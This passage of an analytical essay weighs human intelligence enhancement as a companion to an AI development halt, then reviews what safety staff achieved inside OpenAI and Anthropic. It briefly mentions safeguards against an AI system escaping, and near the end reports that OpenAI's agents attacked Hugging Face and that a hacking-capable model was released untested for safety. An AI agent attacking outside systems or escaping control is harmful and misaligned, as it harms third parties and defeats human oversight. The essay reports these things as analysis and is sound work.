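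The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues worked through a case in which selection from ten embryos raised the expected IQ of an average couple's child to 106. The child had about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. The team also tested the method on height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five. That is still better than guessing, since the families had about ten children each. But the genetic score for height explained more of the variation in height than any published genetic score for IQ explains of the variation in IQ.

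Couples can buy these tests anyway. Orchid screens embryos for risks such as schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, and Herasight also offers IQ predictions. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports Herasight's finding that selecting for one good trait rarely worsens another. Most of the evidence behind the industry comes from models and adults' DNA. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, still calls such screening experimental.

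For alignment pessimists, the main problem is that the effect is too small. Seven IQ points is less than half a standard deviation, and Benson-Tilsen wants seven standard deviations. If every couple's children were seven points smarter, about seven times as many people would have an IQ above 160, which might matter a good deal to science. But only a small minority of couples use IVF, and Branwen doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans ever would.

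### Many generations in a dish

*How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by enthusiasts, agrees that simple embryo selection won't be enough. It estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos and only 11.5 from selecting among two hundred. Larger gains would require methods that aren't limited to what two parents can produce in one attempt.

Shulman and Bostrom's own candidate was iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would

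1. score a batch of embryos and choose the best;
2. take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
4. repeat this until the gains are large enough.

They thought each round might take six months or less. If every round added 7.3 points, ten rounds would add 73 points in about five years, and reaching 105 points, Benson-Tilsen's seven standard deviations, would take fourteen or fifteen rounds. The real gains would shrink over successive rounds, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that selection depends on, and the score becomes less accurate as the embryos' genomes get further from those of the people in the original studies.

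MIRI has been interested in iterated embryo selection since 2009, when Shulman first described it there. MIRI's *New Paper* says it might be the only kind of enhancement, apart from brain emulation, with effects large enough to change humanity's odds substantially. The main obstacle is still making eggs and sperm from stem cells, as *Iterated embryo selection* notes. Scientists have made progress in mice, but they would need a protocol that works reliably in human cells through many rounds of selection. They would also need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding. The child might have little genetic connection to the couple raising it, and few parents may want that.

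Benson-Tilsen prefers methods that need far fewer embryos. A laboratory could edit stem cells, or breed cells in a dish and keep those with the best chromosomes, until one cell had an excellent genome. He estimates this could raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations for roughly $100,000, once scientists can make cells go through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, and then keep growing. He multiplies ten by an accuracy of about a third to get a gain of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. With Herasight's corrected accuracy, the gain would be about 67 points. Both are well short of his target of 105 points, which would require raising the score by about sixteen standard deviations even with the higher accuracy.

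Benson-Tilsen thinks the hard part is turning that cell into a baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active as an embryo develops. A cell grown in a dish has the wrong marks, and nobody can yet reliably set the right ones, which he calls the main bottleneck.

Editing an embryo directly would avoid that problem, since the embryo already has the right marks. *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016) points out that editing can also work on a single embryo, while selection needs several. But polygenic scores are a poor guide to what an editor should change. A score often relies on a marker that only sits near the variant that has the effect. People usually inherit the two together, so the marker works well for prediction, but changing it does nothing. An editor would have to find the variants that cause the effect, and then make hundreds of changes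 without damaging the rest of the genome.

Cloning doesn't require this knowledge. Branwen estimates that a clone of a suitable donor could be three or four standard deviations above average in intelligence, even after allowing for the part of the donor's intelligence that didn't come from genes. But a clone can't be expected to be smarter than the donor, so cloning could produce more people like the best scientists, but not the people smarter than Einstein that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

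### Enhancing adults

Methods that work on adults would save the two decades that a baby takes to grow up. Their backers mostly expect smaller gains.

Gene editing could change the DNA in a living adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit on the gain is two or three standard deviations, which would still be enormous. However, the treatment has to reach a large share of the brain's cells, and editing sometimes damages DNA. Many of the relevant genes act during childhood, so changing them later may achieve little.

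Brain implants could in principle carry information between distant parts of one brain, or between two people's brains, much faster than nerves or speech can. Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect within one brain would take more than a million connections. Current implants have fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. He guesses that linking two people might take only a hundredth as many connections, so it could be possible sooner, but he isn't sure it would make either person much better at philosophy.

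An emulated brain could run faster than a biological one and be easy to copy. Scientists understand fairly well what neurons do in less than a second, but much less about the slower changes that thinking and learning also depend on. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cited a prediction market that gave emulation a 48% chance by 2039. The comments also include a good reason to discount that figure, since bettors have little incentive to correct a market that won't pay out for over a decade. Emulation could also backfire on pessimists, because AI developers might learn from a half-finished project how to build the AI that pessimists are trying to delay.

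### Beyond the observed range

Every estimate of a gain above about fifty IQ points is an extrapolation. Association studies measure the average effect of each variant among people with fairly ordinary genomes, and a polygenic score adds these effects together. The sums work well within the normal range, but nobody can check whether they still work for a genome with thousands more favourable variants than any human has had.

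Benson-Tilsen discusses what he calls Algernon's law, the idea that if a simple change made brains better without a downside, evolution would probably have made it already. Large gains may therefore come with side effects that go unnoticed in smaller ones. He also gives several reasons the law might not rule out large gains, including that evolution removes harmful mutations only slowly and that modern people can support a brain that burns more energy or needs help at birth. Enthusiasts add that breeders have made chickens far heavier than any of their wild ancestors, though those chickens often have serious health problems, partly because breeders cared more about meat than about health.

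Herasight's researchers looked for side effects across 20 psychological traits in American children and found that a higher score mostly went with fewer problems, including less inattention and fewer psychotic-like symptoms. This is reassuring about a gain of 7 points but provides very little evidence about a gain of 100, because almost none of the children were near that range.

No one would know what an IQ of 205 meant either, because test designers set their scales by testing ordinary people and there is no group to test at that level. The Herasight score comes largely from a short quiz on words and numbers. Benson-Tilsen admits that IQ is a very imperfect stand-in for the ability to solve hard problems but considers it good enough. That seems right for comparing people today, since those with high scores do better on average in most intellectual jobs. It is much less certain that adding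 ever more of the genetic variants linked to higher quiz scores would produce the originality that alignment may require.

One way to find out would be to go in steps, raising children perhaps two or three standard deviations above average and watching how they develop before trying stronger enhancement. This would be much safer, but each step would take years.

### Law, safety and objections

Embryo selection faces few legal obstacles in the United States. Live Science (2026) reports that companies have no agreed standard for how accurate a genetic score must be before they use it, that little forces them to disclose the studies behind their products, and that misleading advertising rarely has consequences. Light regulation helps the industry grow quickly, but one scandal could lead to strict rules.

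The law on stronger methods is much tighter. Many countries ban human cloning. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's annual budget to stop the agency from considering trials of embryos with heritable edits, so nobody can lawfully begin one. A Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison in 2019 for producing the first babies from edited embryos. A company could move to a more permissive country, but it would still need skilled staff, investors and willing parents.

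Even a friendly regulator would want evidence of safety. Branwen expects it to be hard to prove that people born from laboratory-made eggs will have good long-term health. Scientists can learn a lot from animals, but not whether a change harms a person's mind at thirty. If regulators waited for the first children to turn ten before allowing more than a handful, most enhanced children would be born a decade later.

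Some objections to enhancement would remain even if it were perfectly safe. A baby can't consent to the changes. Benson-Tilsen replies that its parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity, which answers the worry about the child's welfare but not the lack of consent. Karavani and colleagues mention the abhorrent history of eugenics, though they also cite a scholar who thinks parents have a duty to select the best children they can. On inequality, Branwen predicts that if only today's IVF patients could choose from hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite. Any of these objections could lead to a ban, and Benson-Tilsen himself calls changing the DNA that children inherit the most politically contentious approach.

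### The timetable

Before an enhanced researcher can help, someone has to develop a method, treatment and pregnancy take about a year, and the child needs roughly twenty years to grow up and train. Only the time needed to develop the method is open to much debate. In an overview that mostly dates from 2016 and 2017, Branwen estimated that laboratory-made eggs were more than five years away and iterated selection more than ten, possibly decades. The 2032 and 2040 dates in the table are assumptions, and 2032 is optimistic.

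| Method | First works | First births | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, up to about 7 points | Already available | 2027 | 2047 |
| Stronger embryo methods, 50 points or more | 2032 | 2033 | 2053 |
| The same, with slower progress or a long safety trial | 2040 | 2041 | 2061 |
| Editing or implants in adults | Unknown | – | Already adults |

A prodigy might start useful research at sixteen, shortening the timeline by four years, but many people don't do their best work until their late twenties, which would add nearly ten years.

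The forecast dates for AI are much sooner. Wiblin's earliest date for fully automated AI research is 2027, and Kokotajlo's even-odds date is the end of 2028. Alexander's slower forecast puts the point of no return perhaps as late as 2044, but even then a child born from embryo selection next year would be only seventeen. If biologists get a strong method working in 2032, the first children born from it would be eleven in 2044.

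Large amounts of money or help from AI might bring the method forward by several years, but the children would still take just as long to grow up. Gene editing and brain implants in adults could arrive before the dates in the AI forecasts only if they worked within a few years, and nobody has yet shown that either can raise a healthy person's intelligence.

According to Branwen, the first baby selected with polygenic scores for several traits was born in mid-2020. That child will turn twenty in 2040, the year superintelligence arrives under Plan A.

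## Why enhancement is held to need a halt, and whether it would reduce the risk

Yudkowsky and Soares promote enhancement on condition that a halt comes first. Without a halt, enhancement looks useless to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. A child conceived today needs about two decades to become a researcher, and MIRI's *The Problem* says the institute would be "moderately surprised" if smarter-than-human AI were still that far away.

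### Too slow to win a race

Yudkowsky has summed up his advice to humanity as "back off and augment", in that order. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, he and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Even if today's AI helped doctors produce people much smarter than Einstein, those people would have to align a superintelligence faster than companies could build an unaligned one. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to manage it, and want a large number of enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on the problem.

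They also reject the hope that people could upgrade themselves as fast as AI improves. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares the attempt to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody would have finished one before the car, even with a twenty-year head start. Brain implants have a similar problem, because screens already deliver words to the brain quickly. To do better, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows how to do that.

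Yudkowsky and Soares care more about the judgment of enhanced researchers than about their speed. Alchemists often wrongly believed they were close to making gold, which did little harm, but researchers who wrongly believe they have aligned a superintelligence may not get another attempt. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people slightly more intelligent than him would notice when they were fooling themselves. This is a guess, since nobody has observed people that intelligent, and extra intelligence might also help people defend their mistaken ideas.

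### Something for a halt to wait for

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reaches the same conclusion by considering what would happen during a halt. In his 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for reproductive genetics to help, he calls a pause a top priority, then asks, "But what is a pause for?" He argues that governments can probably stop large training runs but can't easily stop people thinking up better algorithms, so the danger would keep growing. He compares a pause without a long-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat and never patching the hull.

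If enhancement is the only lasting solution, he argues, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. Suppose enhanced researchers would need 30 years to solve alignment, including the time to develop the method and raise the children, and a halt would last 25. Campaigners could close the gap by extending the halt five years, or biologists could by finishing five years sooner. Under Plan A, which ends in 2040, the gap is too wide for either to close. Enhancement fits much better with Plan S, which could last for decades.

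### The reversal test

A halt would give enhancement time to work, but that helps only if more intelligent people would make humanity safer. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen argues that they would. He reasons that making many people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably lower the risk. This is the "reversal test", which he takes from Nick Bostrom's work on enhancement. It is meant to identify people who oppose a change only because they are used to things as they are.

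Enhancement might not reduce the risk. A world where nobody had an IQ above 120 would be worse at almost everything, including aligning AI, but it might also take centuries longer to build superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen himself raises another objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of every reason he can think of that enhancement might do harm, including many he doesn't believe. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could weaken whatever control they now have over dangerous technology. The current level of intelligence could then be the safest in the short run, even if it isn't ideal.

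He also argues that intelligence helps good projects more than bad ones, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than cutting one open. People trying to build powerful AI can learn from failed attempts, but people trying to align a superintelligence may have to get it right the first time, so careful thought in advance should matter more to alignment.

Part 2 contains a good reply to this. AI developers can run experiments, combine new techniques with older ones, and divide the work among many people. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments, because the most important problems may appear only in systems that are too dangerous to build. They also need to understand why earlier approaches failed before they can usefully look for new ones. Thousands of fairly clever newcomers might therefore speed up AI development a lot and alignment very little, while a few extraordinary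 thinkers might matter more to alignment. Today's embryo selection adds about five IQ points, so it would produce many more fairly clever people than extraordinary thinkers.

### Enhancement could shorten the halt

Inspectors can look for large data centres, but researchers can work on the theory of AI with ordinary computers. Theory also depends heavily on difficult ideas, so Benson-Tilsen expects enhanced people to speed it up more than they would speed up large training runs. Enhancement would probably help regulation less, because regulation depends on explaining the danger to legislators and giving voters time to absorb it, and most of those people wouldn't be enhanced.

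If advances in AI theory could eventually make a halt unenforceable, enhancement would help only if it sped up alignment research more than AI theory. Suppose theorists would need thirty years to find an algorithm that made a halt unenforceable, and enhanced researchers arrived in year 25 and doubled the speed of all research. The last five years of theory would then take two and a half. Alignment researchers would do five years' work in that time, so they would have made no more progress when the algorithm was found than they would have without enhancement.

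Benson-Tilsen hopes that many enhanced people would refuse to do dangerous AI work. He writes that most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, and that smarter ones would see more quickly that they were building a "self-detonating terabomb". Other researchers might also find it harder to dismiss a warning from many people who were plainly more capable and knew more about AI.

People who are already very intelligent don't provide much support for this hope. A commenter on part 2, who assumed their own IQ was 145, pointed out that millions of people score higher and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter's first figure, 11 million, came from a chatbot and later fell to about 7.5 million, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. The reply accepts that how well enhanced people would think about strategy is probably the "most salient crux".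 Kokotajlo has made a similar point about the many people with high IQs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their staff show that intelligence doesn't reliably stop people from racing to build AI, though not that it makes them want to, since these companies hire for ability.

### Would enhanced people share our values?

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI doesn't, because enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. Critics reply that relying on smarter people is a worse version of the AI companies' plan to let AI solve alignment, since a company can inspect and retrain a model but not a person. This reply seems to treat two different problems as one. Researchers have a lot of experience with the motives of very clever humans and almost none with those of superintelligent machines, although their experience with humans stops well short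 of an IQ of 205.

Shared human values don't rule out a power grab either. Yudkowsky and Soares would try to prevent one by starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in a well-designed institution. But nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic, so this plan suits adult enhancement better than the reproductive methods that seem most likely to work. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it to approved people would be impractical and ethically fraught. An institution could still choose its staff carefully from enhanced adults, but the people it rejected could work for an AI company.

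Part 2 suggests that the first users might be unusually willing to break rules. Parents who choose a controversial technology may be overconfident about technology in general, and may want their children to share their ambitions. Enhanced people might also form a close community whose members make the same mistakes, while everyone else trusts them too much. Since scientists can measure IQ far more easily than wisdom, they might produce people who are much more capable but no more careful. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without the self-control.

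He answers many of these worries by saying that they describe problems which already exist. If society turns talented people into reckless AI developers, someone has to fix that, and fixing it will take talent too. This is a good reason to work on education and public debate alongside enhancement, but it doesn't show that the benefits of enhancement would arrive before the extra risk.

### Why Kokotajlo left it out of Plan S

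In July 2026, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* asked why Plan S, the long shutdown, didn't include enhancement. Kokotajlo said he had written the smaller scenarios in less detail and left their endings open. He also considered enhancement less important than its supporters do. The world could also prepare for superintelligence through better public reasoning, widespread lie detectors, monitoring that protects privacy, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe.

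He could also imagine enhancement making things worse. "Superbabies" might race to build superintelligence and succeed sooner because they were smarter. Brain implants might make people slightly insane, and a million users might start building superintelligence in their basements while scientists were still working on a safer version. Finally, he knew the subject would upset people and didn't want to raise it unless he thought it mattered.

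The commenter thought most of his alternatives were obviously much weaker. They argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, nobody would be having this conversation, and that a world three standard deviations higher would probably have options people today can't think of. They expected that most enhanced people wouldn't want to race and would try to stop those who did. Enhanced people might even put off superintelligence for much longer, or run trusted people's minds on fast computers instead of building an AI from scratch. The commenter believed Kokotajlo preferred Plan A partly because he couldn't see what people would do with the extra time in Plan S, and replied that "HIE [human intelligence enhancement] is what we'd do differently with the extra time." They compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

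Kokotajlo then realised that the commenter wanted to raise the whole world's intelligence, not just produce "a tiny subpopulation of super genius kids somewhere". He thought a worldwide rise would be almost impossible within thirty years. Most people find the technology abhorrent, and he expected them to change their minds only after the first enhanced children had grown up, which would take at least forty years. He thought a worldwide rise would still be very unlikely after sixty years, even under a ban that held off AI for a century. He asked whether the commenter expected governments to make enhancement compulsory.

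His reply is convincing about enhancing the whole population, but most supporters of enhancement don't need that. Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance enough people to solve alignment, and Benson-Tilsen wants many more geniuses. Kokotajlo's main remaining argument against those plans is that the geniuses might race. The commenter's best argument is limited in a similar way, because a small group could help solve alignment without making voters or governments any wiser.

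Ordinary measures can raise a whole population's intelligence a little. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works against lead poisoning, does this for less than a dollar per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen said that would be fantastic if true. But the gains stop once the lead is gone, and he mainly wants more people at the very top of the intelligence range.

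### What it could cost the campaign

Kokotajlo's reluctance to discuss enhancement points to a practical problem with advocating it alongside a halt. Benson-Tilsen puts public opinion at roughly 45 to 55 on using reproductive genetics to prevent disease, and 30 to 70 on using it to raise intelligence, the use that matters to pessimists. If those rough figures are right, most people oppose that use, and advocating it could weaken the broad support a halt needs.

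When Benson-Tilsen proposed enhancement to the effective altruism movement in March 2026, he got some hostile replies. One person called it a form of eugenics that would damage the movement's reputation and its work in poorer countries, and said they were tired of writing the same comment every six months. Another feared that countries that adopted enhancement would come to treat their neighbours as inferior. Benson-Tilsen answered that he opposes eugenics and wants parents to choose freely. These replies show that enhancement can divide a small movement already interested in extinction risks, but not how many voters would stop supporting a halt because some of its supporters also favour enhancement.

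Yudkowsky and Soares try to keep enhancement separate from the campaign for a halt. They tell readers who dislike enhancement that they can all work together on shutting down frontier AI development and argue about the rest afterwards. This is sensible for a coalition, but opponents can still quote the pair's website on enhancement. Researchers can also work on enhancement without presenting it as part of the campaign, and many of the same techniques would help parents avoid passing on diseases.

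### Enhancement without a treaty

Enhancement might still be useful without a treaty if superintelligence took a long time to arrive. Benson-Tilsen thinks it's a mistake to be more than 80% sure that AGI will come within fifteen years. He believes current systems got most of their abilities by copying human work and still lack much of the flexible intelligence that produced it. He admits that if AGI comes within fifteen years, reproductive methods will be "almost totally useless".

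To show that acceleration could still be valuable, he assumes a constant yearly chance, r, that AGI arrives if it hasn't already. The chance of reaching year t without it is (1 − r)^t. If faster research meant that enhanced people removed the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, the chance of survival would rise by

(1 − r)^40 − (1 − r)^50

That is about 5 percentage points if r is 5%, and about 1 point if r is 10%. Someone who was 90% sure that AGI would arrive within fifteen years, and gave it a 5% chance each year after that, would still gain about 1.1 points. If they were 99% sure, they would gain 0.1 points.

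These figures rest on assumptions that favour enhancement: that extra effort would save ten years, that enhanced people would then be certain to remove the danger, and that everyone would die if AGI came first. If enhanced people had only a 50% chance of success, the gains would halve.

AI could also be held back without a treaty, if investors lost confidence or a war destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt has a 5% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 40% chance of lasting thirty years. The chance that a halt gives enhancement enough time is then 2%. If there is also a 10% chance that AI would take thirty years without a halt, the total rises to 11.5%, most of it from futures with no treaty. For someone who thinks that the chance without a halt is only 1%, the total is about 3%, and two-thirds of it depends on a halt. The earlier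 formula, which multiplies the value of enhancement by q, therefore suits people who expect superintelligence soon but undervalues enhancement for people who don't.

Benson-Tilsen adds that so few people work on enhancement that a newcomer could make a large difference. He asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation, or the third on accelerating enhancement. According to a guess in a reply under part 2, between $200 million and $1 billion could make strong reproductive methods technically possible within five to ten years. That guess is untested, and the children would need further years to grow up.

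Methods for adults would avoid that wait, and he says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop them. Without such a project, he doubts they would arrive sooner. Geneticists can learn from people who are already alive, while someone testing a brain treatment might wait a year for one result from one volunteer. Animals can't replace people in these tests, because there is no good way to compare an animal's intelligence with a human's.

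He also suggests that a believable plan for curing diseases with the help of more human geniuses would weaken the case for building AGI. He expects the effect to be small, because companies want workers they can copy cheaply and run all day, which enhancement doesn't offer.

### Could a halt do without it?

Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call enhancement the most promising option they know of, don't claim that a halt needs it. They also recommend investing in several other options that don't involve AI. Kokotajlo told Axios simply that delay gives society "more time to solve the various problems" that superintelligence raises.

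Ordinary researchers might solve alignment if they had long enough. Benson-Tilsen compares their task to that of Ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in fifteen years. But people with brains much like the Greeks' did eventually reach the moon, because they had accumulated enough knowledge and machinery. The comparison is a good argument against expecting quick success, but a weaker one for enhancement, since it suggests that many generations of ordinary scientists can do what one generation can't. Enhancement might therefore be badly needed during a forty-year halt but unnecessary if the halt lasted a century.

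Plan A relies instead on what 80,000 Hours calls a "cautious decade spent solving alignment", with help from AI at about human level. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could reliably check its answer. In one reply, the scenario's team concedes part of this, saying that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and that they should have thought about it more carefully. Human-level AI could still start helping immediately, unlike enhanced children, so someone who thinks people can keep such AI under control has little reason to wait for the children.

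Another commenter on *AI 2040* wanted to dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips and wait for the world to become more peaceful and democratic. If the deal collapsed, they expected rebuilding the supply chain to take ten to twenty years, which would give governments a chance to revive the deal. They hoped the great powers of 2126 might get along as well as France and Germany do now, and saw genetic engineering as a bonus. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a bigger advantage in a world that had given up its other advanced chips, and could slowly improve its algorithms while negotiations dragged on. His team has tried to model such projects, but he didn't think it was obvious how one would turn out. A halt that lasted until enhanced children grew up would run the same risk for at least two decades.

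## What safety-minded staff have achieved inside AI companies

Safety-minded employees of AI companies already have a track record, unlike a treaty to halt AI development or children with enhanced intelligence. But most of what the public knows about that record comes from the companies or their former employees.

### Ten people at a careless company

Shlegeris made the case for this work in *Ten people on the inside*, in January 2025. He imagines a company in a great hurry, whose leaders sometimes mention the dangers of AI but don't take misalignment seriously. Ten employees do, but they have little political capital, so the company will tolerate their safety work only if that is easier than firing them. Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources and can't make anyone else's job harder.

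Even so, Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. They could collect evidence of danger that might win over their colleagues and put in safeguards that make an AI system less likely to escape. Far more people concerned about the risk would be working outside the company than inside it, and they could design measures in advance for the ten to adopt on a small budget. This is an important part of why Redwood does the research it does.

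He doesn't extend the argument to Anthropic, where so many people already want to adopt sensible precautions that one more adds much less. He thinks Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

Safety-minded staff at a careless company can also do less good if its rivals are careless too. Suppose a single company leads the field and has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Halving that risk raises humanity's chance of survival from 70% to 85%. If three equally advanced companies each have an independent 30% chance, humanity's chance of survival starts at 34%. Halving the risk at one company raises it only to 42%, while halving it at all three raises it to 61%. These invented figures support Shlegeris's wish for every major developer to have at least a few safety-minded staff.

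He sometimes pictures the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter had argued for that figure on the grounds that ten people out of about a thousand researchers would get 1% by headcount, and could get somewhat more because some of their projects would obviously be reasonable for other reasons too. Rohin, another commenter, drew on experience at Google and would instead lower the 1% to perhaps 0.3%, because the team wouldn't be building stronger models and the company would value its work less. He still thought that was enough to do useful safety work.

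Another commenter, Zac, wrote that Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of concerned staff at such a company. Rohin's biggest objection was similar. He thought almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, if only because the safety team has to keep asking busy colleagues for information. He also thought that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, though ten well-chosen ones might. Someone conceded in reply that some of the ten would need more hustle and political skill than safety researchers usually have. The company might also learn not to hire people who keep raising problems, or give its most dangerous project to a small trusted group that excludes them.

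### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI once promised its safety staff far more than Shlegeris's ten could expect. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", spread over that period.

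The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that senior staff routinely refused its requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. The team published research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

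One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and the possible readings differ greatly. If the company's computing power doubled every year, it would use 15 units over four years, where one unit is a year's use of what it had in July 2023. If the team got 0.2 units every year, its share would be about 5%. If it got 0.05 units every year, its share would be 1.3%. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay guessed that his 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised, which is true only on the second reading. On either reading, 3% looks optimistic for ten people at a careless company, given that OpenAI apparently didn't keep its public promise.

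Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and none of Kahn's sources thought the team had received what OpenAI promised. Five of them said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company rehired Altman after a staff rebellion, but another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

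The five sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. If they are right, the team's budget depended on his standing. Shlegeris's measures might avoid this weakness because they need few resources, so a team would have less to lose if its most influential member lost that influence. However, his ten people wouldn't have anyone that influential to begin with.

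OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to that defence but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight other people who had left, including another co-founder, John Schulman. Leike hadn't given up on change from inside, and in his parting message, which Goldman (2024) quotes, he told OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change its culture.

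After the departures, OpenAI changed its exit agreements. It had required people who left to sign terms that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company would fix its paperwork. OpenAI gave way because of the publicity, and its safety team's arguments seem to have had little to do with it.

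### Anthropic's promise to pause

Safety staff at Anthropic could appeal to a written rule, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. First published in September 2023, the policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

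Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to help by handling complaints from customers whose requests were wrongly blocked, deciding who could have an exemption, and making sure that partner companies applied the same protections. Because the leadership had publicly declared the goal, anyone who got in its way could expect to be challenged.

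Anthropic adopted the protections even though they made many people's jobs harder, which is good evidence against the most pessimistic view of work inside AI companies. But Karnofsky isn't sure the protections deserved all the effort they got, and he considers the policy's effect on security mixed, because the focus on preventing theft of the models may have drawn attention away from more ordinary precautions. He also has a stake in the company's reputation, as an employee and as the husband of its president.

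Outsiders can check some of the policy's effects on other companies and on regulation. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and GovAI agrees that such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The regulations require companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

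On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. The company must publish safety goals, grade its own progress on them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by the end of May, so a company can evidently revise a voluntary rule quickly.

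The company and its staff have explained the change in different ways. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the original design. He saw no plausible way to meet the next level's requirements in time without a slowdown that could last years, and he felt enormous pressure to declare that the models hadn't reached that level. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but his account shows a problem with any such promise, because the people who decide whether the rule applies know that applying it could make their company fall behind its competitors.

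Karnofsky pushed for the change for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it. So a safety-minded employee won a major argument inside a frontier company, and the company removed a promise that many outsiders had valued. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break the promise later.

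How much someone thinks the policy achieved depends partly on how they expect AI to go wrong. Karnofsky accepts that helping novices make weapons isn't the highest-stakes danger, but he hopes the experience of guarding against it will carry over to worse ones. He also doesn't think disaster is almost certain unless companies adopt dramatically better safeguards, so he values gradual improvements. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster could accept everything Karnofsky says about Anthropic and still conclude that the policy barely raised n.

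### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky also wrote in February that he didn't believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. That summer, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks. According to Rodriguez, it had found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and it used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. She calls the decision expensive and admirable. But OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

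OpenAI most likely paused the run because of what it had learned about Astra and because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Coxon's resignation can't have been a cause, because he resigned in September, after OpenAI had restarted the run in late August. Safety staff may have mattered a good deal, because somebody had to look for dangerous abilities and tell the executives about them. Outsiders can't tell whether the executives then needed much persuading.

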